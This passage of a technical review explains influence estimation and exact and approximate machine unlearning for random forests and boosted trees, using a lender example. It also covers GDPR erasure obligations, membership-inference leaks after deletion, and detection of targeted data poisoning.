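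BoostIn's lead is therefore good evidence that it can find influential sets, but weaker evidence about single records. If a lender wants to know how one borrower's record affected one decision, most of the effect may come from a changed split, as it did for applicant C, and BoostIn can't detect such changes.

### Later methods

BoostIn assigns a training example no influence in a tree when it ends in a different leaf from the target, even if the two follow the same path until the last split. Choubey (2025) relaxes this rule in *Enhancing Influence Estimation in Gradient Boosted Decision Trees Through Hierarchical Analysis*, a master's thesis at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Choubey's method, BoostInLCA, also uses information from the nodes above the leaves, through the lowest common ancestor, the last node that both examples pass through. In five experiments on 13 data sets, it did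 better than BoostIn in three and about equally well in the other two.

Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, start from a useful fact about boosted trees trained with squared error. If the splits stay fixed, every prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes:

$$f_T(x_e)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}k_j\,y_j$$

The weights $k_j$ depend only on the learning rate and on which examples share leaves, and they account exactly for the snowball effect. For the new loan applicant, C and D each have a weight of 0.22, A and B 0.14, and E to H 0.07. If C had repaid instead of defaulting, the prediction would have been 0.73 instead of 0.51, as long as the splits stayed the same. A different outcome for applicant E, whose BoostIn score is almost zero, could still move the prediction by 0.07.

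The 2026 version of the paper compares AXIL with BoostIn, TREX and LeafInfluence on 20 regression data sets. In one test, Geertsema and Lu changed individual training outcomes and kept the splits fixed. The average correlation between a method's scores and the true changes in prediction was about 0.67 for TREX and 0.28 for BoostIn. AXIL's was necessarily 1, because its weights are exactly what the test measures. BoostIn's low correlation shows that it measures something else, which fits its weaker results on label edits.

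Their other test is more informative because it retrains the model. They adapted Brophy and colleagues' removal test for single targets, ranking the training examples by the absolute value of their scores and measuring how far the prediction moved in either direction. AXIL was best or statistically tied for best on 18 data sets, BoostIn on 11 and TREX on 9. On the *Titanic* passenger data, removing the examples selected using AXIL moved predictions by 14.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for TREX and 7.2 for BoostIn.

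The change to the test favors AXIL somewhat, since AXIL explains predictions and BoostIn was designed to explain loss. AXIL was 4 to 10 times faster than BoostIn on most of the data sets. For regression with squared error, AXIL now looks like the stronger choice. But its exact weights don't apply to boosted classifiers trained with the usual logistic loss, because their predictions are not weighted sums of the outcomes. A lender using a standard boosted model to predict default would still need BoostIn or one of the other approximations.

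## What the methods offer for deletion requests, audits and attribution

Deleting a borrower's record from a trained DaRE forest takes little compute. It is less clear how far a lender must go in deleting such records, because European regulators let companies weigh the cost of erasure against the risk to the person.

### What the law asks of a trained model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Article 17 lists six grounds for a request, such as withdrawn consent or data the company no longer needs. It also lists exceptions, including a legal duty to keep the data. A company has one month to respond and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous.

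The right extends to a trained model only if the model itself contains personal data. For such models, the French data protection authority, CNIL, names retraining as the most effective way to erase someone from them, with filters on their outputs as a fallback (*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, January 2026). Developers may refuse a request if meeting it would be disproportionate, given the sensitivity of the data, the risk to the person and the cost.

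Two of CNIL's examples suggest when a developer may refuse an erasure request. If a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model, the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. But if an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for a claim, the developer must in principle offer a solution. A lender's forest is closer to the insurance model. CNIL also warns that if unlearning techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today. Fast deletion therefore weakens the argument for refusing requests because of cost.

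Developers can also argue in their defence that they can't find a particular person's data inside the model. CNIL accepts this in general for now, but not for models that explicitly store training data, such as support vector machines. A DaRE forest stores a list of training records in every leaf, so a lender using one would struggle to make this argument.

Whether a model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside these rights, still depends on the case. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted new guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), an announcement from the Maltese regulator, the IDPC.

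Legal scholars also disagree about how much Article 17 demands. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts CNIL's position with that of Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that people can demand full retraining because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. Brophy and Lowd's theorem was meant to provide such a guarantee for random forests. *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report commissioned by the EDPB, lists DaRE among the few methods likely to be effective. The report dates from March 2024 and doesn't necessarily reflect the EDPB's official position.

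### What exact deletion leaves in place

Deleting a record from one forest doesn't remove it from anywhere else, including back-ups. In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that half of the responding authorities raised concerns about back-ups. Some organisations just waited for a newer back-up to overwrite the old one.

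Copies of the model are harder to track. If the lender has shared its forest with a partner, the partner's copy still reflects applicant C's data. Grasshoff and colleagues call models derived from a shared one "models in the dark", because companies usually know little about anyone more than one step away in the supply chain. CNIL suggests contracts that require users to run only a regularly updated version.

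The deleted record may also have influenced choices made before training. Brophy and Lowd used cross-validation to choose the depth and number of trees, the number of thresholds and the number of random layers. Exact unlearning treats these settings as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the lender would have chosen different ones without C. One record will rarely matter much here, but many deletions could, and Brophy and Lowd note that the settings may need retuning as the data change. They also turned each category into its own yes-or-no column before training. If only one borrower was a beekeeper, the beekeeper column would remain after that borrower's record was deleted.

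### Can an attacker still detect a deleted record?

Membership inference attacks use a model's behaviour to work out whether a record was in its training data. Brophy and Lowd write that because DaRE deletions are exact, such attacks are "guaranteed to be unsuccessful" for deleted records. The reasoning is that deleting a record produces each possible forest with the same probability as training without it, so an attacker can't tell from the predictions whether the record was deleted or never included.

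This would be correct if deletion were exact and the attacker saw only the updated forest. Even then, the attacker might still conclude that C was in the data, for example because a very similar borrower remains, but the attack would work no better than it would against a forest trained without C. The published rule for replacing thresholds is not always exact, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold for DaRE as described.

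The guarantee also assumes that the decision to delete doesn't depend on the model. In the lender example, a coin toss decides whether the one-split tree uses income or debt payments. The income tree gives C a 25% chance of repaying and the debt tree gives 83%, so C might ask for deletion only if the lender uses the income tree. In that case, if the lender keeps the original coin toss, deleting C always leaves an income tree, whereas retraining with a new toss would give a debt tree half the time. This dependence could arise in practice when people ask for deletion after an unfavourable decision.

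A more serious leak arises when someone can query the model both before and after a deletion. Suppose a tree that can split only on income gives the new applicant a 25% chance of repaying before C's deletion and 33% afterwards. An attacker who knows that the lender deleted one record and that the split stayed the same can deduce that the group had four borrowers, one of whom repaid, and that the lender deleted one of the three who defaulted. The attacker now knows that the deleted person had a low income and defaulted.

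Brophy and Lowd acknowledge this leak and point out that it affects every unlearning method. Grasshoff and colleagues cite attacks that went further and reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence. DaRE may make it easier than full retraining does to compare the forests before and after a deletion. It keeps most of the forest's random choices, so the differences come mainly from the deleted record. After a full retraining, chance differences between the forests would partly hide the record's effect.

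Deleting several records before releasing an updated model makes it harder to link a change to one person. CNIL allows companies to handle requests together through periodic retraining, as long as they meet the deadlines.

Borrowers also have no easy way to check that a deletion happened. Brophy and Lowd suggest that exact deletion reduces the need for verification, but this helps only borrowers who trust the lender to run the algorithm. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, describes how a provider could fool existing tests or report only those with favourable results.

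### Newer ways to delete from forests and boosted trees

For random forests, DynFrs now looks like a better choice than DaRE. Wang and colleagues proved that its deletions are exact, and it saves time.

- **Across trees:** Each record goes into only a fraction $q$ of the trees. With $q=0.1$ and 100 trees, deleting a record affects ten trees, each trained on about a tenth of the data. Retraining those ten takes about a hundredth of the work of retraining 100 trees on all the data, or $q^2$ in general.
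- **Across requests:** If a deletion changes the best split at a node, DynFrs discards the branches below and marks the node for rebuilding. It rebuilds only when a prediction needs that part of the tree, and then only along the path the prediction takes.
- **Within trees:** Each node draws its candidate thresholds uniformly between an attribute's lowest and highest values, and redraws them if that range changes. The best of a few candidates is less likely to change after a deletion than the best of all possible splits.

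DynFrs also avoids the problem in DaRE's proof, because its candidate thresholds depend only on the attribute's range and not on the outcomes.

On nine data sets, DynFrs deleted single records 22 to 523 times as fast as DaRE, even with delayed rebuilding switched off. With $q=0.2$, it also predicted better than DaRE on eight of the nine, by at most half a percentage point. In a mixed stream of additions, deletions and predictions on the Higgs data, a change to the training data took 0.12 milliseconds on average and a prediction took 1.3 milliseconds. Delayed rebuilding moves some of the work from deletions to predictions, which could matter to a company that needs very fast predictions.

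Deletion is still harder in boosted trees, where each tree depends on the earlier ones. Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, add and delete records in an existing model without changing the number of trees. Their algorithm goes through the trees in order, checks whether each split is still the best, and retrains the branches below any split that isn't. To save time, it tolerates some changes in the best split and recalculates the errors only after retraining part of a tree. Because of these shortcuts, the result only approximates the retrained model, though Lin and colleagues aim to get as close as possible. An approximation may be enough for removing outdated data, but it is a weaker basis for a deletion request.

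An exact alternative is to limit how far each record's influence can spread. Magalhães, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets*, split the training data into five shards, train a separate XGBoost model on each, and combine the five models' predictions. Within a shard, training can proceed in slices, with a checkpoint saved after each. To delete a record, the method retrains its shard from the last checkpoint before the record entered. This follows SISA, an earlier sharding design that Xue and colleagues class as exact. Exactness here is relative to retraining the same sharded system, which is a different model from a single XGBoost ensemble trained on all the data.

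| Data set | Full retraining of one XGBoost model (seconds) | Deletion with one slice per shard | Deletion with three slices per shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoT-23 | 5.29 | 2.12 | 1.36 |
| GeNIS | 3.99 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Accuracy stayed almost the same. But the timings are close to a best case, because Magalhães and colleagues put all the records they would delete into one shard. On IoT-23, they deleted 0.01% of the training data, or about 69 records. Requests from 69 unrelated people would almost certainly affect all five shards, and most of the time saved would be lost.

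Two other approximate methods cover cases that these leave out. *FUTURE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the splits of any tree ensemble with smooth functions, adjusts the thresholds by gradient descent to weaken the influence of the deleted records, and copies the new thresholds back into the original trees. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forest via Method of Images* (Zhang and Ting) handles a forest that was never designed for deletion by adding a few trees trained on copies of the deleted records with the opposite labels.

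### Finding harmful training data

In an audit, the lender starts with a bad result and looks for the training data that caused it. To find wrong labels, the lender can simply check the records that the model fits worst. Influence scores are more useful when the harm is limited to particular predictions.

In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker plants a few malicious training examples so that the model gets one chosen case wrong, while its overall accuracy hardly changes. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd try to find both the target and the planted examples. They look for predictions on which a small group of training examples has unusually high influence. That group is likely to be the planted examples, and removing it should correct the prediction with little effect on others.

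Hammoudeh and Lowd found that existing influence estimators often missed the planted examples because they favoured training examples with large losses. A model may fit a planted example well for much of training, so the example's loss and gradient stay small. They corrected this by dividing each gradient by its size, so that only its direction counts. In the best cases, the corrected estimators found all the malicious examples without flagging any clean ones.

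Those experiments used neural networks for text, images and speech, so they don't show that the method works for trees. BoostIn could have the same weakness, since its scores depend on how large the remaining errors are. In a boosted yes-or-no classifier, each example's gradient is a single number, and dividing it by its size leaves only its sign. The score would then mostly reflect how often two examples share a leaf and whether they have the same outcome, which is close to what TreeSim measures.

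The lender can also audit its model through trial deletions, removing some training data from a copy and seeing what changes. Surve and Pradhan's *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses this approach to explain unfairness. Their system, FairDebugger, searches for groups of training records that share certain attributes and whose removal would make a random forest's results fairer. If the lender's forest favours older applicants, for example, the system might test removing records of young borrowers with short credit histories.

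The number of possible groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. FairDebugger uses the Apriori algorithm to reduce the search. If a group contains too few records, so does every narrower version of it, and the system can skip them all. It then uses machine unlearning to estimate how the trees would change without each remaining group. Surve and Pradhan tested it on three real data sets and found that the explanations agreed with earlier studies of the same data. The groups are therefore useful leads, but the lender would still have to find out why those records have this effect.

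DaRE's speed advantage over retraining is smaller for groups of records than for single records. If the lender wants to test removing 1,000 records, deleting them one at a time at the average speedup of 257× would take almost four times as long as retraining. Deleting them in a batch reduces the work, but retraining may still be faster for large groups.

### Do the two papers disagree about leave-one-out explanations?

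In 2021, Brophy and Lowd suggested that DaRE could make leave-one-out explanations practical for random forests. This would involve deleting one record, checking how a prediction changes, restoring the forest and repeating the process for the next record. On the Higgs data, retraining once for each of the 8.8 million training records would take about 1,300 years. At DaRE's average of 0.283 seconds per deletion, deleting each record in turn would take about 29 days, plus the time needed to restore the forest after each deletion.

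DaRE also makes the comparison less noisy because a deletion keeps most of the forest's random choices. The lender should therefore need fewer repetitions to measure the effect of one record when explaining its predictions. Keeping those choices also helps an attacker compare two versions of the model.

The 2023 finding that leave-one-out rankings are a poor way to choose sets of records doesn't contradict the 2021 suggestion, which was about computation and single records. The finding also concerns boosted trees, and neither paper tests leave-one-out rankings on random forests. The problem could be milder there, because a forest averages over independently trained trees, so a changed split in one doesn't affect the others. But it probably wouldn't disappear, because if two borrowers have identical records, removing one can have little effect on a forest while the other remains.

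DaRE could make the 2023 study's remedy, recomputing the ranking after each removal, more practical. With 30,000 training records, choosing ten this way takes about 300,000 trial deletions. At DaRE's average speedup, these take as much work as about 1,200 retrainings, which is feasible for a small model but still a lot of computation for a large one.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over to large neural networks

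DaRE works because a record affects each tree through counts along a single path, which the algorithm can correct. Neural networks have no such counts. Training adjusts their weights in many small steps, each starting from the weights the previous steps produced, so an update based on one record affects every later update. Shrishak lists this as one of the main obstacles to deletion. Subtracting a record's own updates would not be enough, because without that record the others would have produced different updates, and nearly every weight would probably have ended up at least slightly different. Trees change abruptly, which makes them awkward for gradient methods but helps with deletion, because a split either changes or stays exactly the same.

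Shrishak identifies sharding as the best-known way to delete training data exactly from deep networks. It retrains the part of the system that was trained on the record, so deleting even one record from a large model can require a long and expensive training run.
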